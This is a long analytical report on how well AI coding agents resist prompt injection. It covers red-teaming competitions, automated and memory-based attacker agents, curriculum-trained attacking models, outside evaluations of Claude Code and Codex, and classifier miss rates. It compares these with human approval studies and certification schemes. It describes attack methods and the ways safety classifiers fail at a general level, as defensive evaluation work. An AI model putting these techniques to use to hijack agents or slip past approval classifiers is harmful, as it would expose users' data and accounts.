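For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a participant could score again by changing a few words of a successful attack.

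The organisers gave attackers favourable conditions. Participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, the organisers asked companies to switch off their extra filters, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That is fair for the same people working under real conditions, but a more skilled attacker could do better than the average participant.

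### Borrowed attacks

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though there were only 44 of these attacks. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier Gray Swan competition, that attacks carried over to other models 15% to 50% of the time.

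A developer with a robust model can get a very low attack success rate by testing it with attacks taken from weaker models. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, but 2,635 of them came from other models.

Some borrowed attacks do work against many targets. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hired ten testers could easily have failed to hire that person, and would then have had no way of knowing which attacks it had missed.

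CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions for models that already resist known static attacks. CAISI has also compared models itself, and found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than the leading American ones.

But human attackers may also be succeeding less often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They built a stronger attacker to test whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection.

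### Attackers that remember

Their attacker is a swarm of AI agents divided into teams. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, tries texts on the target, posts notes on a shared board and can see the other teams' best attempts. When the swarm succeeds, it can save the result in a database of strategies for later attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the swarm on 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker's goal was usually harmless, like the request to write "Ahoy" in Mara's README. In one, the attacker wants an agent that is booking a tutoring session to also record someone's vital signs in a health app. The swarm reliably got models to do such things, including some models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. All the targets became easier to attack when the swarm ran on a more capable model.

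Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, such as getting a model to record vital signs for a stranger, to separate two abilities: ignoring instructions from the wrong person and recognising a dangerous action. A successful attack in these tests doesn't show that an attacker could steal anything, because the same model might still refuse to send the stranger a password. However, the researchers add that attackers can build a harmful result from steps that each look innocent. They also switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models. The finding about attacker capability matters most for old test results, because an unchanged agent can become less safe when someone else releases a better model.

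Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, built an attacker with a memory to test coding agents. After each success, it stores the goal, the steps it took, the tools it used and its own comments on what worked. Given a new goal, it looks up the most similar past successes, favouring short ones, and uses them to decide what to try. It can also use existing jailbreak tools. In many of the tests, the target's code runs in a sandbox, where a script checks whether the harmful effect occurred, so an attack doesn't count as a success if the target agrees to the request but writes broken code.

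Guo and colleagues report that RedCodeAgent succeeded more often than existing jailbreak methods, took about as long as one of them alone, and found weaknesses they missed. Its targets included the commercial products Cursor and Codeium. But it mainly simulates a user who asks for something harmful, so its success rates don't apply to text that a stranger plants in a repository.

Like a fuzzer that uses feedback, an attacker with a memory becomes more effective during a campaign, so its early failures understate the danger. The order of the tests also affects the results. A developer who starts the attacker with an empty memory may measure a lower attack success rate than one who starts it with a year of records. RedCodeAgent saves only successful attacks, so if the coding agent resists every attack, the memory stays empty unless testers add attacks that worked elsewhere.

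### Attackers with a limited budget

Real attackers face limits. They pay for computing time, a company may close an account that sends thousands of hostile prompts, and a maintainer may delete a planted comment after only a few agents have read it. Nasr and colleagues ignored these limits because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

Still, when the evolutionary search succeeded, it usually needed few enough queries for one person to make in an afternoon. The median was between 13 and 46 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

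The attacker can also make these attempts on a private copy instead of on the victim, as GPT-Red did before attacking OpenAI's vending machine, and then plant only the version that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a rehearsed attack can have a good chance of working on its first real attempt.

The stranger would know less than the competitors did, because Mara's exact request and conversation are private. That should lower the success rate, though CAISI's attacks worked in environments they were not designed for.

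The objection is stronger on where attackers can practise. Attacks on weak models rarely work on robust ones, so a criminal can't stay out of sight by practising on a free model at home. Practising on the real target means sending it hostile prompts, which its developer may notice. Many criminals will also reuse attacks they find online rather than adapt them, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters help against such people. A static test is a reasonable guide to the risk they pose, but a company with valuable secrets also needs to know what a determined attacker could do.

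Budget curves plot the share of successful attacks against the number of attempts, so readers can find the success rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. In the Gray Swan results on Schneier on Security, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Opus 5 was therefore safer against those attacks even when its attacker had 15 times as many attempts. A curve also shows how much limiting attempts would help. Cutting an attacker from 15 attempts to one would reduce the success rate against Sol from 20.0% to 3.1%.

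A person may spend half an hour on one attempt while a program makes hundreds, so a curve comparing them should show time or money as well as the number of attempts.

A search for attacks can stop improving before it reaches the limit of what attackers can achieve. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% after 800 queries, while the competitors together succeeded in all 29. The comparison is uneven, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search ran once, and the best person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Even so, the competitors' results show that the 31% of scenarios where the search failed were open to attack.

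### When every attack fails

Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant had failed. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of attempts like those. Willison took the failures as a sign that training had made such attacks much harder, but warned that they provided "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

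Three months later, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed how widely attackers' success rates can differ. The researchers attacked GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, two less robust relatives of Sol, on a benchmark of 560 injection cases in shopping, daily life and work on GitHub. They began with two published methods for training an attacking model, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each method made ten attempts per case, or 5,600 on each target, and no attempt succeeded. Even if the ten attempts on each case are counted as one, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.5%.

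The attackers failed because they had never learned anything. An attacking model trained in this way makes a group of attempts and compares the successes with the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains at least one of each is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With K = 10 and s = 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 1,000 provides any training signal. If s is zero, no group does, and more computing time won't help.

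Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on easier targets first. They trained it on the weaker GPT-5 nano until the attacker could sometimes beat Luna, then on Luna until it could sometimes beat Terra. They used PISmith's training method and a small, freely available model.

| Attacker's training | Success against Terra within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Terra only (PISmith) | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
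| GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

The attacker from the last row succeeded against Luna 93.8% of the time. It had trained on the GitHub cases, which raised the overall figures somewhat, but it still succeeded against Terra in 31.7% of the shopping cases, which it had not seen. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model it had never trained on.

The 0.5% bound was correct for attacks from PISmith trained directly on Terra, but it would have been badly wrong as a bound on Terra's vulnerability to attacks in general. Other evidence already suggested this. In the results on Schneier's blog, Gray Swan's attacks had succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% of the time against Luna.

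Testers can guard against this mistake by first trying their attacker on an agent with known weaknesses. An attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on the older GPT-4o mini did well against that model, so it would have passed a check against a weak agent. But even after further training on Luna, it beat Luna in only 1.4% of cases. A useful check therefore needs an agent nearly as robust as the one under test, such as the previous release with a weakness that the developer has since fixed. If the attacker can't find that weakness without being told about it, its failure against the new release is poor evidence that the new release is safe.

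## Outside evaluators and independent assurance

When a developer attacks its own product, readers have to trust that it tried hard, counted fairly and published the bad results. An outside evaluator can replace some of that trust with evidence, but how much depends on what the evaluator was free to do. Independent assurance here means a judgement by a party that chooses its own tests, has enough access to run them and can publish adverse results. Anthropic's case for auto mode in August 2026 drew on work by two outside firms, Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research, and each arrangement met some of these conditions.

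### The Trajectory Labs test

Trajectory Labs describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a stealth start-up that works with leading AI companies, and it asks applicants for successful jailbreaks of well-known models. Anthropic commissioned the firm to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions that were public on 17 July 2026. The test used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario ran ten times, giving 720 attempts on each model in each setting. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action against the user, such as sending out sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing.

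Anthropic published the percentages below, and the counts follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| The same three models in bypass mode | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

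By the rule of three, the upper bound for each Claude model in auto mode is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. If the ten runs of a scenario always agree, only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is about 4%. Pooling the three models' results doesn't lower the bound much, because they all faced the same scenarios.

A breakdown by scenario of Sol's 42 successes in Auto-review mode would help show which bound is more realistic, but Anthropic gave only the total. Each scenario ran only ten times, so the successes must have come from at least five scenarios and could have come from as many as 42. If they came from five or six, runs of the same scenario nearly always agreed and the cautious bound is the better one. The missing breakdown also makes Sol's own rate uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 8% if the runs were independent, and about 2% to 14% if each scenario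 counts as one observation.

All these bounds apply only to attacks produced in the same way. The attackers had optimised theirs against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. Anthropic points out that the attacks were therefore new to every model in the test, which is a real strength. But nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 or the approval classifier responded, so auto mode was tested only against static attacks, even though the attacks had been adaptive against Opus 4.7. A system can resist every attack developed against another model and still have serious weaknesses, as Yin and colleagues showed when their attacker went from no successes against Terra to a 45% success rate after better training.

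Trajectory Labs also used its own browser integration, a thin layer over Chrome's standard functions, with both products. This made the comparison fairer but left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own Chrome extensions. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a user might have.

The comparison with Codex may be biased in either direction. Sol ran at its highest level of reasoning effort and the Claude models ran one or more steps below theirs, so Anthropic did not handicap its competitor on effort. Attacks tuned on a Claude model might be expected to work better on other Claude models, which would also favour OpenAI. But Anthropic knew a good deal about Opus 4.7's weaknesses from its own testing and could train later models to avoid them, even without seeing these scenarios. Chance is an unlikely explanation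 for the gap. Even if only five scenarios succeeded against Sol and none succeeded against a given Claude model, two equally vulnerable agents would produce a result this lopsided in Claude's favour about once in 32 tests.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the comparison, but its own figures were in the same range. Four days before Anthropic's article, OpenAI reported that indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time in its own tests, according to TechRepublic. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its approval system, warns that the system can make mistakes, especially in adversarial contexts, and is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

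### How much of the result was due to auto mode

Anthropic published the test in support of auto mode, but the test provides little evidence of auto mode's effect because the attacks almost never succeeded against Anthropic's models without it. About two of 2,160 attacks succeeded in bypass mode, and none did in auto mode. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred in the bypass runs.

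The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguards, since the number of successful attacks against Sol fell by 69% between Full Access and Auto-review. The cause of that drop is still uncertain. OpenAI explains that Auto-review checks only requests to cross a boundary, such as the edge of the sandbox, so the boundary itself may have stopped some attacks and the reviewer others.

Anthropic has better evidence of what auto mode adds, but it comes from an internal test. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports on the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on that model succeeded. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and attackers had ten attempts per scenario. All models in this table used extended thinking.

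| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The results for Mythos 5 are the most useful because attackers often beat that model when it had no protection. They broke it in 71 scenarios, and auto mode stopped them in all 71. If those scenarios are typical, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of such weaknesses that remain open to the same attackers. Auto mode made much less difference for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which already resisted nearly every attack without it.

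Anthropic ran the test that isolates auto mode, and that test covers a different product. The outside test of Claude Code mainly shows that its models are robust. Neither can replace an outside test in which attackers adapt to auto mode itself.

The system card also reports a result that helps interpret Trajectory Labs' clean record. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. Anthropic used a version trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 scenarios without safeguards and in 4 with an input probe. With the probe on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 27% of the time. Trajectory Labs' clean record would therefore not be very surprising even for a product that a persistent attacker can break in one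 coding scenario out of ten.

The Shade results don't reflect auto mode's classifier, which might have blocked some or all of the successful attacks. The numbers are also noisy. When Anthropic switched on the probe for Mythos 5, broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, although it's hard to see why a warning about hostile text would make a model more vulnerable.

### Apollo Research's pilot

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, focused on the classifier. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the classifier missed. Its three collections of attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures.

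Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

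The held-out set makes this much better evidence than a retest of the shared attacks would have been. Anthropic could have passed such a retest by adding one rule for each attack on Apollo's list, but those rules would not have helped with attacks it had never seen. The improvement on the held-out set has to come from something the two sets have in common, such as the classifier's better information about where data is going.

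In a hypothetical test of 1,000 held-out attacks, the old classifier missed 120. The new one catches 60 of those 120 but misses about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught, which leaves 78 misses. Nearly a quarter of these are new, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixes can do this kind of damage in ordinary software. Some of the new misses may only be noise, because a language model can judge the same action differently on two occasions. But such noise would move about as many attacks in each direction, so it could explain about 18 of the 60 newly caught attacks. At least 42 would need another explanation, so the hardening probably worked.

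It is harder to judge how far the result generalises. The same team wrote the shared and held-out attacks in the same fortnight, so both sets may draw on the same ideas. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks, so readers can't put a confidence interval around either rate. Anthropic also combined the two sets in the overall figures. Since it could tune the classifier on the shared attacks, the miss rate on the held-out ones may be above 7%.

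Apollo also finalized its held-out attacks before it tested the new classifier, whereas a real attacker would study the change when choosing attacks. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) quotes a security researcher who reported a series of weaknesses in another Anthropic coding product. He says that each patch closed one hole and showed him where to look next.

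The pilot is hard to reconcile with Wu's remark, taken literally, that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack", because the classifier still missed about 7% of attacks after hardening. The remark holds only if "mitigated" means "made less likely to succeed", and few users would understand it that way. Anthropic warns that Apollo built these attacks to find the classifier's failures, so 7% isn't the miss rate to expect in normal work.

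A 7% miss rate and no successful attacks in 720 attempts are compatible because they measure different things. Apollo started with the harmful action and tested whether the classifier would stop it. In the Trajectory Labs test, the attack first had to persuade the agent, and it almost never did. Multiplying 0.09% by 7% gives about one success in 15,000 attempts, but only if the model and the classifier fail independently. An injected request that looks like ordinary work might well fool both.

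### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. Independence in choosing the tests is probably the most important kind. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't remove the ones it expected to fail. In a commissioned test, the client still makes many other decisions, including which product to examine, which competitor to include and when to stop.

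OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's benchmark ranked OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in opposite order. In OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, TechRepublic reports, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. In Gray Swan's benchmark, with 15 attempts, the rates were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. A customer who used OpenAI's figures to choose the safest of the three would have picked Luna, which had the highest attack success rate in Gray Swan's benchmark. The differences between models in OpenAI's tests are small and may be partly chance, but those in Gray Swan's are large.

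A firm that depends on a few AI companies for its income has a reason not to embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to hold back. That alone doesn't discredit its results, since companies pay their own financial auditors too. The payment structure also matters, because a firm on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it finds anything, while competitors in a prize contest earn more by breaking the product. Public bodies can be among a contest's sponsors, as they were for Gray Swan's competition.

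The more access an evaluator has, the stronger the attacks it can attempt. Trajectory Labs tested the public versions of both products, so others could in principle check its result without Anthropic's help. An evaluator that could also see every classifier decision, or switch off one safeguard at a time, could find out which layer was stopping the attacks and then search for attacks that get past both layers.

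The right to publish matters most when the results are bad. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch. The firm's own write-up, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. So a paid evaluator can publish adverse findings if its client agrees. Apollo published an account of its pilot, but Trajectory Labs appears not to have published one of its test, so readers have only Anthropic's.

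A developer that controls publication can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. If a product fails in 4% of scenarios, a test of 72 independent scenarios has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, so one such result is good evidence that the product fails less often than that. But if the developer commissions five of these tests from five firms and publishes only the best, the chance that at least one finds no failures is about 23%. There's no sign that Anthropic did this. An evaluator could rule it out by announcing the test before running it and committing to publish whatever it finds.

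The last part of independent assurance is retesting. Apollo tested the classifier again after Anthropic changed it, which is unusual and valuable. The Trajectory Labs result covers Claude Code version 2.1.205, and Anthropic has not reported a repeat of the test on later versions. If the developer alone decides when outside evaluators retest, it can wait until after a good release.

### Certificates for a stated attacker

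Other industries have long relied on outside evaluators when buying security products. In the late 1990s, governments began using Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a document called a security target, which specifies the product's version and configuration, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then examines the product and tries to break it. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

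Common Criteria also has a method for describing the attacker. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product and equipment it requires. They add up the ratings to get the attack potential. A certificate can then state that the product resists attackers with basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high attack potential. If the laboratory finds a practical attack within the stated level, the product fails at that level.

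Evaluators could rate the stranger in Mara's repository the same way. The stranger needs a few hours, moderate skill, public information, a free account and an ordinary computer, so the attack would rank near the bottom of the scale. A claim that Claude Code resists attackers with basic potential would therefore be modest by the standards of smart cards, but more useful than a claim about every attack. Any outsider could refute it with one reliable attack that a person of moderate skill can write in an afternoon.

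Buyers can also expect far too much of a Common Criteria certificate if they look only at its level and ignore its assumptions. In 2002 Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000 at the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny, which was high for a commercial operating system. The requirements behind it assumed well-managed users who were not hostile and made at most casual attempts to get past the security. The certificate was accurate, but Microsoft went on fixing serious weaknesses that real attackers could exploit.

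The method fits coding agents badly in two respects. First, a smart card that resists an attack today will usually resist it tomorrow, but an agent may follow a hostile comment once in 500 readings, so evaluators have to report the attack's success rate and the number of attempts instead of a pass or fail. Second, a Common Criteria evaluation can take many months. A product like Claude Code may go through dozens of releases in that time, so the certificate would describe a version that few people still use.

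| | Who chooses the attacks | Who pays | Access | Who publishes | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything | Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| Trajectory Labs' test | Outsiders, without showing Anthropic | Anthropic | Public versions | Anthropic | No reported retest |
| Common Criteria | The laboratory, within the developer's security target | Usually the developer | Design documents, and source code at higher levels | The certification body | Review or new evaluation |

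### Graded audits of AI companies

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the leading AI developers. Fortune (2026) summed up its purpose as stopping AI companies from judging their own work. AVERI and authors from many other organisations also published a long proposal for how such audits should work.

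Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". Trajectory Labs' test was narrower than an audit because it evaluated a public product. An audit would also examine the systems the developer uses internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

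That wider view would help answer the questions that attacks on the product can't. An auditor at Anthropic could check Wu's narrowest statement, that the company had mitigated every issue its red-teamers found, against the red-teamers' reports and the record of fixes. The auditor could also count the outside tests Anthropic had commissioned and find out whether it had published them all. An outsider would need access to the company's records for both tasks but wouldn't have to invent a new attack.

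Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. These run from limited to very high assurance, with more access and a more comprehensive assessment at each level, according to the DeepLearning.AI news article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. According to a summary of *Frontier AI auditing*, the proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and treats the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

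These assurance levels grade how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's findings, whereas the levels of attack potential in Common Criteria grade how strong an attacker the product resists. An auditor with excellent access might show conclusively that an agent fails 5% of the time. A buyer of a coding agent would want to know both how strong an attacker it resists and how thoroughly it was tested.

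There are reasons not to rely on audits for this purpose. They are slow and expensive, they give outsiders access to secrets that thieves would want, and an auditor with a checklist may be worse at finding attacks than motivated competitors. An audit of the company would work best alongside a continuing contest to attack the product. Anthropic's system cards used to include results from live bounties in which participants attacked its newest model directly. When Anthropic published the card for Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model.

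State law does little to require independent checks of security claims about coding agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far they involve outside evaluators. It forbids false or misleading statements about those risks but does not require an audit. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A stolen access token would rarely cause that much harm, so a claim about prompt injection in a coding tool would normally fall outside the law. Audit rules in any other state, including Illinois, would apply to such a claim only if they covered ordinary product security as well as catastrophes.

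Under general consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about any product. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of misleading users about its encryption, and Zoom settled the case. But a regulator can only show that a security claim is deceptive if the claim is specific enough to be false.

### What a checkable claim has to state

A developer can make a claim about mitigation definite by stating seven things. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs test supplies most of them.

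| What to state | In the Trajectory Labs test |
|---|---|
| Attack class | Indirect prompt injection through text results and browser screenshots |
| Attacker's budget | Attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten runs per scenario; the effort spent on optimising them is not public |
| Version | Claude Code 2.1.205 with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 |
| Settings | Auto mode, high reasoning effort, the evaluator's browser integration |
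| Harm counted | Irreversible actions such as data theft, fraud and credential phishing |
| Uncertainty | No successes in 720 attempts per model, which gives an upper bound between 0.4% and 4% |
| Expiry | None |

Developers leave the attacker's budget vague more often than any other entry in the table, although it can change the result the most. If a developer reported only that its product had resisted "expert attackers", readers couldn't tell whether the attackers were human red-teamers or a program like OpenAI's GPT-Red, which did far better than people on the same scenarios. Hours of skilled work, number of attempts and computing cost would all describe the budget better.

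Version numbers need care because a product can change while its name stays the same. On 6 August, the day before Anthropic published its comparison, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and left the previous one in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. Someone who read about Sol's 5.83% that week and then used Sol in ChatGPT would have been using a different model from the one tested.

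Anthropic explains that in auto mode, Claude Code applies a user's own permission rules before passing a command to the classifier, although it sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. The classifier therefore checks a smaller share of commands for a user who has added many narrower rules than for one who has added none.

An evaluation leaves out failures that fall outside its definition of harm. Trajectory Labs' scenarios concerned irreversible actions. If the stranger in Mara's repository persuaded her agent to write a subtle weakness into the calendar, the change could still be reversed at the end of the session, so it might not count as a successful attack.

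The claim could expire on a fixed date, as many certificates do, but for a coding agent it would be better for it to lapse when the developer changes the model, the classifier or the list of permitted actions. It could be renewed once somebody has repeated the test. The test took only 720 runs per model, so a developer could feasibly repeat it for each major release, provided that the evaluator kept writing new scenarios.

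Anthropic could use this test to defend roughly the following claim. In July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 with Opus 5 in auto mode resisted 72 unseen prompt injections, each run ten times, that attackers had tuned on an older Claude model. At 95% confidence, fewer than 4% of similar scenarios would lead to data theft, fraud or another irreversible harm. This claim applies only until the model or the safeguards change.

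The company's staff claimed more than that. In a Twitter post that Willison quotes, Shihipar wrote that they should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads hostile text and can send information out. Testing against 72 borrowed attacks can't establish that anyone has defeated such a general danger.

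On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to the August article announcing that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. Anthropic is now relying on the same evidence for more apps, although the article states that its data concern Claude Code specifically. Other apps have different tools and read different material, and Fu and colleagues found that moving the same hostile text to another place could raise its success rate from 2% to 98%. Anthropic's own tests of browser scenarios in Claude Cowork provide some evidence about one of these apps. The note tells users that under auto mode "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", but Apollo's figures, further down the same page, show that the hardened classifier doesn't block all risky actions.

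## Comparisons with human approval and records of real use

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it argued mainly that auto mode was safer than the manual review it replaced. Anthropic wrote that in several months of testing against an average user clicking through prompts, auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. One reliable attack would disprove a claim that no attack succeeds, but this relative claim holds as long as people would have let more attacks through. To support it, the developer has to measure people as well as its product, and people's results depend on who they are, what they have to lose and how the prompt describes the action.

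### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

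The testers refused 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Of these, 137 were stopped by both, 800 by auto mode alone, and 6 by the testers alone.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode allowed 6 of those and stopped the other 137. It also stopped 800 commands that the testers allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands (10.4%).

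Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and human testers caught 13.6%. Having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have helped very little, because testers refused only 6 of those 116. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Some commands were probably harder for both auto mode and the testers to recognise. Others may have been less dangerous than Anthropic intended, in which case approving them was reasonable.

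Anthropic did not publish the commands or say how many different ones it used. If every tester saw a different command, the 95% confidence interval for auto mode's 89% runs from about 87% to 91%. If the study reused 20 commands, the result might rest on only 20 separate judgements, and the interval would run from roughly 68% to 99%. Even 68% is far above the testers' rate, so auto mode's advantage on these commands holds in both cases.

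People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the gap between people and auto mode, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

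### What the testers had to lose

A tester who approved a destructive command risked nothing of their own. Approving it may even have been sensible if the tester assumed a codebase built for a study was disposable.

Other research suggests that the setting affects what people approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Several interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. People might therefore refuse requests more often in their employer's repository than the testers did in the study.

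The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could instead have made them more careful than usual. Their experience is also unclear. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while its chart, as described in Willison's post, calls them developers. These biases would have to be very large to reverse the result, because people would need to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often to match auto mode.

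The choice of commands is a more serious limit on the study. A clearly dangerous command tests whether the reviewer recognises danger, which the classifier does well. The classifier missed 17% of 52 cases of real overreach, usually because it misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Users have an advantage in judging this. If Mara asks her agent to delete old branches, she knows whether she meant her colleague's branches too. That kind of knowledge didn't help the testers, because the swapped command had nothing to do with what they wanted.

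An attacker would also try to make a command look like an ordinary step in the task. That would make the command harder for both people and auto mode to catch, and the study can't show whose catch rate would fall more.

Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in these sessions. Auto mode rarely did so in the company's earlier test, but a fair comparison would include both error rates for people and for auto mode.

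### Approval in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But most prompts concern harmless commands, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved refusal. To detect carelessness, researchers need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, which the tester study measured.

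Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they read and push back on some plans. However, a user may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design, so we can't tell from the 39% how many commands users ought to refuse.

Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve every use of a programming language such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

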